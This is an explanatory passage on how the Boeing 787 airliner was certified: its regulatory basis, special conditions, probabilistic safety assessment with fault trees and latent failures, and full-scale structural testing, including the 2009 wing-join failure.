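# How engineers gain confidence in an airliner such as the Boeing 787, and why machine learning does not fit the same method

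## What it means to certify an airliner

In aircraft certification, a government authority decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to enter service. In the United States that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The manufacturer has to show that its design meets published rules. If the authority agrees, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design rather than any individual aircraft. Failures that would destroy an airliner must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, which is too rare to confirm just by flying the aircraft and counting accidents. Much of the confidence therefore has to come from knowing beforehand what the aircraft will do.

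The Boeing 787 is a twin-engine, long-range airliner that the FAA approved on 26 August 2011. It was harder to certify than most airliners because several of its main features had little precedent in large airliners and the existing rules did not fully cover them.

### The aircraft

The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Type Acceptance Report* (2020) describes the 787 as the first large airliner with an all-composite primary structure. The primary structure is the set of parts that carry the flight loads, including the fuselage and wing, and the composite is carbon fibre set in plastic. This material allows a higher cabin pressure and larger windows than conventional construction, but it burns, bends and breaks differently from aluminium, and regulators wrote most of their structural rules for aluminium.

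The controls are fly-by-wire, which means that computers receive the pilots' movements as electrical signals and command the actuators that move the control surfaces. The software in these computers sometimes acts by itself. For example, if the aircraft goes too fast, the software blocks nose-down trim and can raise the nose.

Most jets also use hot compressed air from their engines, called bleed air, to pressurise the cabin and keep ice off the wings. The 787 does both electrically and starts its engines electrically too, so losing electrical power is more serious than on an older design. Its avionics have a "common core" of shared computers, which run programs for functions that once had their own separate boxes. Its data networks link systems ranging from flight control and navigation to the airline's business systems, passenger entertainment and internet access.

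Boeing also kept less of the detailed design in-house on the 787 than on earlier programmes, and passed design and production work to several tiers of suppliers. *Boeing 787–8 Design, Certification, and Manufacturing Systems Review* (2014), by the Boeing 787–8 Critical Systems Review Team, a joint panel of FAA and Boeing specialists, found that no other US aircraft manufacturer had shared this responsibility on such a large scale.

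### The rules the design had to meet

Every approval starts from a certification basis, which is the set of rules, as amended by stated dates, that a design must meet. For large airliners, the core of this basis is Part 25 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA revises through numbered amendments. The basis fixes the amendment level because otherwise each new rule could force the manufacturer to redesign the aircraft.

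The rules the 787 had to meet changed during certification anyway. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) on crashworthiness listed Part 25 amendments 25-1 through 25-117, with two provisions held at an earlier level. By the time the FAA approved the 787-8, it had to meet Part 25 through amendment 25-119, plus amendments 25-120, 25-124, 25-125 and 25-128, with exceptions, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The longer 787-9, which the FAA approved in June 2014, had to meet every amendment up to 25-128, except for a handful of paragraphs that stayed at other levels.

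The NTSB dates Boeing's application to 28 March 2003, whereas the European data sheet, EASA (2025), gives 1 October 2006. The two dates are probably compatible, because the 787 was delayed. A US application for a large airliner stays open for five years, and a manufacturer that takes longer has to accept the rules from a date no more than five years before the certificate. The 787 was certified more than five years after March 2003 but within five years of October 2006.

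The shift had practical effects. After production had begun, the certification basis gained a rule that people must be able to see outside, in all lighting conditions, before opening an emergency exit. The FAA gave Boeing a temporary exemption while it developed new external lights, and the exemption eventually covered aircraft up to the 126th on the line.

Amendments deal with technology that regulators already know. When a design has a novel or unusual feature and the rules lack adequate standards for it, the FAA writes a special condition, a rule for that one aircraft model, which must secure a level of safety equivalent to the existing rules. The original 787-8 had fourteen. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand summarises each of them, and these five correspond to the features above:

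| Feature | What the special condition required |
|---|---|
| Composite fuselage | In a survivable crash, at vertical speeds up to 30 feet (about 9 metres) per second, protection equivalent to that of earlier wide-body aircraft |
| Composite wing fuel tanks | Acceptable survivability after at least five minutes in a pool of burning fuel |
| Electrical systems in place of pneumatic ones | Continued safe flight and landing with all normal generators out of action |
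| Networks that also serve passengers | No way for anyone to alter or harm the control and airline systems from the passenger network |
| Lithium-ion batteries | No self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure |

Most of these specify a result and leave the design to Boeing. Some also use older aircraft as the benchmark, which is a sensible way to judge a new material when nobody has decades of service experience with it. The weakness of special conditions is that whoever writes them has to know how the new technology can fail. Aviation had little experience with the batteries. According to the NTSB, the FAA drew on problems that makers of mobile phones and electric cars had met when it wrote its March 2006 issue paper (a working document in which the agency and the applicant settle such questions).

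A certified aircraft may also not meet every rule as written. If a design misses a requirement but compensates for it, the FAA can make an "equivalent level of safety" finding. The 787's passenger oxygen system delivers a pulse at the start of each breath instead of the flow that the regulation specifies. The FAA accepted it based on tests that measured oxygen saturation in people using the masks at various altitudes. An exemption goes further and excuses the manufacturer from all or part of a requirement. One of the 787's exemptions covers single elements in the engine fuel control whose failure could produce high thrust that the pilots did not command. The regulation prohibits single failures of this kind, but the FAA granted the exemption because the failure is rare and the aircraft is only briefly exposed to conditions in which it would be uncontrollable. The certificate therefore means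 that the aircraft complies with the rules except for a list of departures that the authority has examined and recorded.

### From plan to certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The first two cover the application and the certification basis. In the third, the manufacturer drafts certification plans that state how it will demonstrate compliance with each regulation, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA evaluates these methods, called the means of compliance, before the manufacturer relies on them. This order matters because a company that chose its test after seeing the results could nearly always find one that its design would pass.

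In practice the phases overlap. After lithium-ion batteries on 787s overheated in service in 2013, the NTSB traced how the electrical power system that included them had been certified. Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it intended to use the new battery type. The FAA approved the first certification plan in December 2005 and a revised one in January 2007, but did not issue the final special condition for the batteries until September 2007. Boeing's safety assessment of the whole electrical system is dated 16 September 2009. Boeing had to keep the plan current throughout and get FAA approval for each revision.

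The evidence that fills such a plan comes in three broad kinds, which differ in what they can establish.

In analysis, engineers use what they know about the parts and physics to draw conclusions about the whole aircraft, including what happens when something breaks. Analysis can cover situations too rare or too dangerous to test, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions.

Physical tests check those predictions on the ground and in the air. A test is evidence about the design only if the hardware tested matches the drawings, so the FAA carries out "conformity inspections" of prototypes.

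Control of the development process is the least familiar kind. A mistaken requirement or a fault in a program does not wear out like a bearing, and engineers usually cannot assign it a meaningful failure rate. They have to show that the way they worked finds and removes such mistakes. This is called development assurance. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

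As the evidence arrives, the FAA makes findings of compliance, first on details and then on the whole aircraft. The manufacturer certifies that the design meets the agreed basis, and the FAA issues the type certificate.

A factory can still build an approved design badly, so the FAA also assesses the manufacturer's quality system and issues a separate production certificate, which shows that the company can repeatedly build aircraft that match the design. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can enter service.

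### Who does the work

The manufacturer and its suppliers produce nearly all the evidence. For the 787's batteries, the French company Thales and its Japanese supplier GS Yuasa did the analyses and qualification tests, and Boeing reviewed and approved the results. The FAA's certification office in Seattle oversaw the programme. Boeing remained answerable to the FAA for compliance, even for work done by its suppliers' own suppliers.

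Other countries' authorities can build on the original approval, a step called validation. EASA validated the 787-8 on the same day the FAA certified it, but against its own requirements, with 26 special conditions. Several of these match the FAA's fourteen special conditions, but others, such as those on human factors and on falling and blowing snow at the engine intakes, have no FAA counterpart.

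Some of the people who act for the regulator work for the manufacturer. US law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection, and through its Organization Designation Authorization programme, it authorises whole companies to perform certification functions on its behalf. Boeing has a unit that does this work, which FAA (2026) describes as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. The unit's powers can include issuing airworthiness certificates, an authority that the FAA withdrew for the 787 in 2022 and fully restored in July 2026. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the order that governs its own certification staff, also applies to these designees.

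Supporters of delegation argue that it brings in experts the regulator does not have enough of and frees the regulator's engineers for the most safety-critical questions. Critics reply that it amounts to self-certification, since the company under review pays the reviewer. The FAA rejects that description. The check remains under delegation, but its value depends on whether the company's reviewers can say no to their employer. Boeing's delegated representatives witnessed the qualification tests on the batteries.

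### What "predictable" means

An aircraft system is predictable if engineers can state in advance how it will respond, including to failures, in every condition for which the authority has approved it. For example, the special condition on electrical power required Boeing to show, before the 787 carried any passengers, what would happen if every normal generator stopped, and that the aircraft could still fly and land. A system can be predictable even when the world around it is random. Engineers cannot know which gust will hit a wing on a given day, but they can work out the loads that the wing must withstand.

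More generally, EASA treats predictability as the degree to which someone can make a correct quantitative forecast of a system's state. It notes that missing information or too much complexity can limit predictability.

Three other properties are easy to confuse with this one. A system is deterministic if identical inputs, from the same internal state, always produce identical outputs. This is a weaker property because it guarantees only that the answer will repeat, not that anyone knows the answer beforehand. One of EASA's worked examples is an experimental landing aid that uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, to locate the runway in a camera image. With its parameters frozen, such a network can return the same result for the same image every time, but its designers may still be unable to predict what it will return for a runway it has never processed.

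Reliability is the probability that an item will do its job without failing, under specified conditions and for a specified time. An aircraft can remain predictable even when some of its parts are unreliable. The Boeing 787–8 Critical Systems Review Team found that part failures on early 787s had led to turn-backs and diversions, but concluded that the aircraft met its intended level of safety, partly because redundant systems compensated for defects. Half the team came from Boeing and the rest from the agency that had approved the design, so its conclusion was not independent, but the distinction it relies on, between the reliability of parts and the predictability of the aircraft, is sound.

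Predictability also does not require any one person to understand the whole aircraft. No single engineer could do so for the 787, because its design work was spread over so many companies. The understanding is recorded in requirements, drawings, analyses and test records, and it remains complete only if these pass intact from one company to the next. The review team found cases where they had not. One involved the access doors on the fuel tanks, some of which must resist impact. The original design made it physically impossible to fit an ordinary door where an impact-resistant one belonged. When the door was later improved, a poorly run change process allowed this feature to be lost, and the two types became interchangeable.

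## How a safety assessment turns hazards into design requirements

In a safety assessment, engineers work out how an aircraft's systems can fail, judge how serious each failure would be, and set limits that the design has to meet. They begin before a detailed design exists and finish by assessing the aircraft that will enter service. For large airliners, the main rule is section 25.1309 of Part 25, which applies to almost every system on board, even the coffee makers. A few kinds of failure, such as bursting engine rotors, have their own rules.

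The regulation is short, and most of the method is in non-binding guidance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), usually cited as Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way to comply, and a manufacturer may propose another. Two guides from SAE International, an engineering standards body, give the working detail. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers development as a whole, including how to check that the requirements are right and that the design meets them. *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the assessment itself. SAE International's *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on applying ARP4754B.

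The 787 predates all of these versions, but the basic approach was the same. When Boeing certified it, the FAA's published guidance was *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which had three classes of severity where the current circular has five. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that updated section 25.1309, manufacturers were already working from a 2002 draft that split the middle class in two.

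### From functions to severity classes

Engineers start with functions, such as supplying electrical power or showing the pilots their airspeed, before considering how the design will perform them. They ask how each function could fail. There is usually more than one way, because a function can stop or continue incorrectly. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Its software may be complicated, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of any prediction. Misleading information can be worse than none. If an airspeed display goes blank, the pilots look at another one, but they may well believe a plausible wrong number.

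Engineers do a functional hazard assessment first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. It produces a list of failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it that one or more failures could cause. Engineers classify each condition by severity, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew can do about it. They also have to consider combinations, because conditions that are minor or major by themselves can be catastrophic together. Combinations matter on the 787 because many functions share the computers of the common core, and one fault could degrade several of them at once.

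The severity class fixes how often the FAA will accept the condition:

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on occupants and others, except flight crew | Effect on flight crew | Must be no more likely than | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on capability or safety | Inconvenience | None on workload | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of capability or safety margin | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less (for reference only) |
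| Major | Significant loss of capability or safety margin | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort, or significantly more work | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of capability or safety margin | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Distress or workload so great that the crew may not do their tasks accurately or completely | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
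| Catastrophic | Normally destroyed | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Engineers expect a probable condition at least once in the life of each aircraft. They expect a remote condition several times across a number of aircraft of the type, and an extremely remote one a few times in the life of the whole fleet. They do not expect an extremely improbable condition ever to happen to any aircraft of the type. Because data on component failures are rarely precise, the FAA may accept a result up to twice the numerical limit for a remote condition and up to three times the limit for an extremely remote or extremely improbable one, and occasionally more.

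Severity also sets the assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for those with no effect on safety. The level determines how rigorously developers must work to prevent design mistakes, which matters most for software and complex electronics. Designers therefore start with two requirements for each serious failure condition, a limit on its probability and a required level of rigor in development.

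All of this depends on judgement. If the engineers overlook a failure condition, they set no limit for it and do not analyse it. They also have to judge what the pilots will do. The FAA does not think anyone can usefully quantify the probability of pilot error, so the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly if a warning is recognisable and the response is not too demanding. The manufacturer has to support that assumption by consulting pilots and human factors specialists, and may need simulator or flight tests in complex situations. Since a 2020 act of Congress, the FAA has put more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots are expected to react.

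### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic conditions goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, the British aviation authority estimated in the 1960s that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. It reasoned that systems on a new aircraft should do no worse, so all their catastrophic failure conditions together should cause no more than one accident in ten million flight hours.

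A limit on the total is awkward to use. Nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until engineers have analysed every system numerically and added up the results. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of one hundred conditions was an assumption. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European regulators worked together before EASA existed, repeated the derivation in *System Design and Analysis* and acknowledged that the figure was arbitrary. If an aircraft had five hundred such conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems would cause five times as many accidents as the original target allowed. If most of its conditions were far below the limit, the number of accidents would be much lower.

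Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don't see* (2026) puts the combined flying time of all 737s at about 482 million hours. Over that time, a single failure condition exactly at the limit would occur about 0.5 times on average, and a hundred such conditions would cause about 48 accidents. The limit applies to each condition separately, so the safety of a large fleet depends on most conditions being well below it.

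The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) brought the 10⁻⁹ figure into American guidance, and the agency has kept it. The FAA justifies the figure by the acceptable service record of aircraft designed this way. It also warns that the numbers are neither accident-rate goals nor forecasts, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

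Section 25.1309 requires engineers to assume that any single component or connection will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result is not catastrophic. Without this rule, a manufacturer could meet the probability limit while letting the whole aircraft depend on one extremely reliable part.

A failure rate of one in a billion hours is too low to confirm by experience, whether for a single part or a whole aircraft. The FAA wrote in 1988 that however long a part has gone without failing in service, "it can never be enough". If a hazard requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour, each can fail as often as once in about 30,000 hours and the pair will still meet the limit. Engineers can measure that rate from tests and service records.

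As a narrow exception, engineers may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not happen, but the FAA does not let them use probabilities to show this. A manufacturer that cannot comply needs an exemption, as Boeing did for the single elements in the 787's engine fuel control.

In 1970 the FAA rewrote section 25.1309 to require manufacturers to consider multiple failures as well as single ones, and accidentally deleted the general ban on catastrophic single failures. The FAA reports that manufacturers kept following the ban anyway, and the agency restored it to the text in 2024.

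In fail-safe design, engineers expect parts to fail and design the aircraft to survive those failures. They can provide backups, keep systems physically apart, warn the crew, make parts easy to inspect, or shape a part so that it breaks harmlessly. One technique is seldom enough. For example, a backup hydraulic pump is of little use if its pipe runs beside the main one and a burst tyre can cut both.

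### Analysing the proposed design

Once the designers have proposed an architecture (the arrangement of parts and the connections between them), the engineers trace each hazard back to its possible causes and each part's failures forward to their effects.

In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take each part, list the ways it can fail, and trace the effect of each failure on the system and then on the aircraft. In 1982 the FAA called this the "what happens if" approach. It is good at finding single failures that matter, but it has become harder to do completely. Modern microcircuits have too many elements to examine individually, so engineers often analyse blocks of circuitry by function and make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, such as that every failure of a block has the worst effect. They also tend to list only the main ways a part can fail, which can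 leave out others that matter. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can defeat the monitor meant to catch it.

A fault tree starts with one failure condition and works down to everything that could cause it. If any one of several events would cause the condition, engineers join them with an "or" and, when the probabilities are small, add them. If several events must all happen, engineers join them with an "and" and multiply the probabilities, provided the events are independent. The failures found in the bottom-up analysis become the lowest branches.

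Engineers use the finished fault tree to identify the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that can cause the failure condition. If a cut set for a catastrophic condition contains only one event, the design breaks the rule on single failures and has to change, however unlikely that event is. Engineers calculate a probability for each of the other cut sets, and the sum must not exceed the limit.

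Conventions for calculating risk stop a manufacturer from making its design look safer than it is. Engineers normally calculate the probability of a failure on an average flight and divide it by the length of that flight in hours. But if a failure matters only during landing, dividing by the length of a long flight would understate the risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic failure at landing is 10⁻⁸. On a ten-hour flight, dividing by ten would give 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit. The FAA has manufacturers divide by one hour instead, so the figure stays at 10⁻⁸ and exceeds the limit.

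Engineers also assign probabilities to weather and unusual events. They must give ordinary icing conditions a probability of 1 because the aircraft is designed to fly in them. For rarer events, the agency publishes accepted figures, such as seven in a million flights for a take-off that the crew abandons close to the highest speed at which they still can. Manufacturers may use a different figure if they have sound data for it.

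If the failure probability calculated from the fault tree exceeds the limit, the designers have to change the design. They might add a channel, require a more reliable pump from a supplier, or install a sensor that detects a failure sooner. Each change becomes a requirement with a recorded reason, and someone has to verify it later. A hazard to the whole aircraft can therefore lead to a requirement for a single component, such as a valve.

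### When backups fail together

Multiplying probabilities is legitimate only if the failures are independent. The following example is illustrative and does not describe a real aircraft.

Suppose that three channels can each do a job alone, that each fails once in 10,000 hours, and that losing all three would be catastrophic. If they fail independently, the probability of losing all three in a one-hour flight is

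10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

This is a thousand times better than the limit. Now suppose that one channel failure in every thousand has a common cause that disables all three, such as a fluid leak above the rack that holds them. The probability of losing everything that way is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

This is a hundred times the limit and 100,000 times the first estimate. A fourth channel would reduce the figure for independent failures to 10⁻¹⁶, but if the leak reached that channel too, the total would still be about 10⁻⁷. To meet the limit, no more than one failure in 100,000 could be shared, and records of past failures will rarely be extensive enough to show that.

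The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The leak would therefore break the rule on single failures even if it were far rarer than in this example.

Engineers deal with common causes by looking for them one at a time, in three studies:

- **Zonal safety analysis** goes through the aircraft area by area. Engineers check what is installed next to what, whether one part could damage its neighbours when it fails, and whether installers or mechanics could make mistakes there, such as routing a cable badly.
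- **Particular risk analysis** takes events from outside the system, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning or a fire, and follows each one through everything it could hit.
- **Common mode analysis** goes back to each "and" in the fault trees and asks whether those events really are independent. Two units might share a power supply, a sensor, a manufacturing defect or a mistaken specification.

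These studies are mostly qualitative, and they mainly produce separation rules, such as requiring two sets of wires to take different routes through the fuselage. They are only as complete as the analysts' list of things that can go wrong. If that list omits a shared cause, a fault tree can give a very small probability of failure that is correct for the causes it includes but too low for the aircraft.

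### Failures that nobody notices

The example with three channels also assumed that all three were working at take-off, but one may already have had a latent failure, which is a failure that neither the crew nor the aircraft's monitoring detects when it happens. For example, a seized backup pump may go unnoticed as long as the main pump keeps running.

The probability that a latent failure is present grows with time since the last check. While this probability is small, it is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the hours elapsed. In a second illustrative example, a backup fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The main unit fails at the same rate, but the crew notices at once. If both have failed, the aircraft is lost. Only the time between mechanics' checks of the backup changes.

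| | Check every 1,000 hours | Check every 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the backup has already failed, just before a check | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| Chance of losing the aircraft per hour, just before a check | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Chance of losing the aircraft per hour, averaged over the interval | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The design meets the limit with the shorter maintenance interval but misses it with the longer one, even on the average figure and with the factor of three that the FAA may allow. The parts are identical in both cases, so the safety case depends on the maintenance interval as well as the hardware.

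An average can also hide a much higher risk on some aircraft. With checks every 10,000 hours, about one aircraft in 200 is flying at any time with a backup that has failed without anyone knowing. The people on that aircraft face a risk of one in a million per hour, a thousand times the limit. Until recently, American rules dealt only with the average. When the FAA changed the rules, it acknowledged that they did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft that could spend long periods one failure away from disaster.

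The new rule took effect on 26 September 2024. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as is practical. These are hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Where manufacturers cannot eliminate such a failure, they must minimize how long it stays hidden. Neither requirement applies if the system would meet its probability limits and the rule on single failures even with the latent failure present.

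The rule is stricter when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then also show that:

- it is impractical to make the system tolerate a further fault;
- once any one latent failure has happened, the probability of a catastrophe from all the remaining active failures is remote, which means about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less;
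- for each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The overall limit of 10⁻⁹ still applies on top of these.

In the illustrative example, the main unit's failure rate of 10⁻⁶ is below 10⁻⁵, so the design meets the second condition with either inspection interval. Only the shorter interval meets the third condition. With checks every 1,000 hours, the latent probability reaches the maximum of 1 in 1,000, while with checks every 10,000 hours it reaches 1 in 100, ten times the maximum. These calculations can't show whether the design meets the first condition. If a simple sensor could report the failed backup, the manufacturer would have to fit one or explain why it was impractical. The FAA also prefers reliable monitoring to periodic inspections.

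A design can meet the old average limit and still break the new rule, though that example does not show this because the longer interval fails both tests. Suppose instead that the main unit failed at only 10⁻⁷ per hour. Even just before a 10,000-hour check, the combined probability would be 10⁻² × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹, which meets the average limit. The design would still break the new rule, because the backup could have failed on one aircraft in a hundred.

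In the FAA's worked example, a latent failure has a probability of only 1 in 100,000 because a check every ten hours would find it. Either of two active failures could combine with it, and their total rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The combined probability is well within the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the design is still unacceptable because an aircraft that already had the latent failure would be too likely to suffer one of the active ones.

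The first condition has a precedent in the loss of Lauda Air Flight 004, which followed two failures, one of them latent, in the system that controls a thrust reverser. A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. The FAA then required a third lock, so that a catastrophe would take three failures instead of two.

Manufacturers objected to part of the FAA's first proposal, which would generally have applied the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure. The avionics maker Garmin pointed out that this included cases where an accident would require four or five separate failures. The FAA agreed to move the limit into guidance for those cases and kept it as law only for combinations of two failures. The agency expects the final rule to cost almost nothing because manufacturers already have to meet very similar requirements that EASA adopted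 in January 2020. The 787-8 and 787-9 were certified to much earlier amendments and did not have to meet the rule.

### Checking the finished design

Engineers often draw the process as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's functions to its systems, analysing the proposed designs, then repeat the work on the final design as they go up the right side. A system safety assessment for each system shows whether its design meets the limits set at the beginning, and an aircraft safety assessment then considers all the systems together.

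Safety assessments take a lot of work. Boeing says it has to submit 31 system safety assessments for the 737-10, the longest version of the 737, and one of its managers recalls seeing a single assessment of 15,000 pages. Some of the 31 cover systems that have not changed from earlier models. Boeing agreed to review and update these as part of the terms for the 737 MAX's return to service, which suggests that an assessment can become inadequate even if the hardware stays the same.

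If engineers are unsure what a failure would do, they may have to test it on the ground, in a simulator or in flight. The JAA made clear that they do not have to test conditions they have already classed as catastrophic.

The assessment also creates obligations for the people who will fly and maintain the aircraft. If the assessment's calculations assume a check every 1,000 hours, that check can become a certification maintenance requirement, which the airline cannot drop to save money. To show why maintenance matters, the FAA cites Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 and killed all 88 people on board. A screw mechanism that helped control the aircraft's pitch had worn out from insufficient lubrication.

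The FAA also expects manufacturers to justify the data and assumptions behind an assessment. If they cannot validate an important assumption, they should add a margin or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. The NTSB had asked for clearer guidance on this after the 787's batteries failed far more often than Boeing had predicted.

### What the numbers leave out

The failure rates in a fault tree describe parts that worked and then broke, not design mistakes such as a wrong formula in a program. The FAA concluded in 1988 that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors left in software after testing, and it excluded software from the numerical method.

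Engineers can sometimes get around this for a simple system by testing everything it can do. A complex system may have states they cannot identify, or far too many states to test. For such systems, the FAA instead accepts evidence of a careful development process, which is called development assurance.

Redundancy does not help with mistakes of this kind either. If the three channels in the first example ran the same program, an error in it would affect all three at the same time.

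## How structural and flight tests check the engineers' predictions

Before an airliner first flies, its engineers calculate how far the wings will bend, where the structure will carry the most stress and how the aircraft will respond to its controls. They cannot test every combination of weight, speed, altitude, turbulence and damage that it might meet in service, so they choose a limited number of conditions, predict what will happen in each, and compare the test results with their predictions. If the predictions were right, the engineers can use the model that produced them for conditions they never tested.

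Boeing tested the static strength of one complete 787 airframe. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, it collected thousands of data points on the wing during every second of the most severe test. A seriously wrong model would be unlikely to match them all, so the test was much more informative than the pass alone. In testing by sampling, where someone tries a product many times and infers from the results how often it will fail, one pass out of one would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 5% of such airframes would pass.

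The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), a guidance circular, says that most of the evidence for a structure's strength will come from analysis, because testing alone is impractical in most cases. But it treats computer models of complex modern structures as reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. If the measurements disagree with the analysis, engineers should find out why, even if nothing broke. For example, if a wing holds the required load but bends in a way the model did not predict, the test shows that the wing is strong enough but does not validate the model.

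How much new testing a structure needs depends on how familiar it is. A new kind of structure normally needs new strength tests, while a manufacturer that slightly thickens a proven part may be able to rely on earlier tests. The circular came out after the 787 was approved, but the FAA says the intent of the underlying rule has not changed since the early 1940s.

### Limit load and ultimate load

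The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines limit load as the greatest load that engineers expect in service. The structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. Ultimate load is normally 1.5 times limit load, and the structure must hold it for at least three seconds without failing. Boeing (2009) put the limit load on the 787's wing at about 2.5 times the force of gravity, so ultimate load is about 3.75 times.

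A strength test depends on predictions of the forces the air will apply to the wing and the stresses those forces will cause inside it. A ground rig can check only the stresses, because the engineers decide how hard the hydraulic jacks push. If they underestimated the force of a gust, the jacks would push too gently and a weak wing could pass. The regulations therefore require flight measurements to validate the calculated loads, unless the manufacturer can show that its method is already reliable.

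Engineers also have to choose which loads to apply. Ultimate load often leaves an airframe permanently bent, so engineers cannot test every severe load case on the same airframe. The FAA lets them combine cases so that a single test puts different parts of the structure under their own worst loads.

### Building up from small specimens

Composites need more preparatory testing than metals. A factory largely creates the material as it makes the part, by laying up sheets of fibre and curing them, and the strength depends on how well it does so. Temperature and moisture matter too. The FAA's *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2009) describes the usual solution, called the building-block approach, in which engineers test specimens of increasing size and complexity:

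- **Coupons** are small, simple pieces of the material. Engineers break large numbers of them to measure how much its strength varies.
- **Elements and details** include features that concentrate stress, such as holes and joints.
- **Subcomponents and components** range from a wing panel to a whole wing or fuselage, and show how loads pass from one part to another.
- **The complete airframe** brings all these parts and their connections together.

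Sampling does matter for the smallest specimens in this sequence. One common standard is a strength that engineers can be 95% confident at least 90% of the material exceeds. The strength of the weakest of 29 random coupons meets that standard, because the chance that all 29 come from the strongest 90% of the material is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. Breaking 29 airframes would be too expensive, so at larger scales engineers test fewer specimens and depend more on whether each behaves as predicted. Boeing's *787 Quality Information* reports more than 100,000 smaller-scale tests in addition to those on major sections and complete airframes.

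It would be difficult to soak a whole airframe in moisture and then load it at its highest service temperature. Engineers can measure how much heat and moisture weaken the small specimens, then either raise the load in the full-scale test or correct for the effect in their analysis. They have to check several environments, because a hot, wet part may be most vulnerable to one kind of failure and a cold, dry part to another.

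Boeing also deliberately broke a 787 wing box, the main load-carrying structure of the wing. FlightGlobal reported that engineers raised the load in steps of 10% up to 130% of limit load, then increased it steadily until the box failed above 150%. It broke where they had expected. This result was good evidence for their model of the wing box, but the test did not reveal a weakness where the wing joined the fuselage.

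### The wing join that failed in 2009

In May 2009, engineers were bending the wings of the full static-test airframe upwards when the composite began to separate where the wings join the fuselage. The damage was at the ends of the stringers, the long rods that stiffen the wing skin. In *Dreamliner deferred*, the Seattle Times journalist Dominic Gates reported that the damage occurred just above limit load, well below the ultimate load the wing had to withstand. It affected all 17 stringers on each wing's upper skin, with matching damage on the fuselage side. Gates relied on two unnamed engineers and was correcting an earlier report that had put the failure just above ultimate load.

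The model had not predicted this. FlightGlobal's chronology reports that strain gauges, which measure how much a material stretches or shortens, gave readings that did not match the calculations. According to a retrospective in Aerospace Testing International, the load was not passing through the titanium fasteners as designed, and stress built up at the stringer ends until the layers separated. Boeing said the affected area was a few square inches.

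FlightGlobal also reported that Boeing had loaded the wings to between 120% and 130% of limit load in April. That is hard to reconcile with damage just above limit load a month later, so one of the figures may be wrong. Boeing blamed manufacturing for the damage, while insiders blamed the design. Boeing changed the join on its flight-test aircraft as well as on the damaged airframe, which fits a design problem better than a defect in one airframe.

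At first Boeing thought it could still begin flying within restricted limits. More detailed analysis kept narrowing those limits until test flights would have been little use, and on 23 June the company announced a postponement. Engineers then made U-shaped cuts at the stringer ends, to direct more of the load into titanium fittings, and reinforced the join at 34 places. They loaded the repaired airframe to its limit on 30 November. Boeing completed its analysis of that test on 10 December (Boeing, 2009), and the 787 first flew five days later, almost six months behind the June schedule.

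The ultimate-load test followed on 28 March 2010. Engineers bent the wings up by about 25 feet (7.6 metres) and raised the pressure in the fuselage to 150% of its normal maximum. The test took more than two hours. On 7 April, Boeing (2010) announced that the airframe had met every requirement.

Testing caught the mistake before anyone flew the aircraft, which supports the method. But the mistake also shows that a model can be right about most of a structure and wrong about one small area. Without a test of the complete airframe, Boeing would have had little reason to doubt the join.

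### Repeated loads and hidden damage

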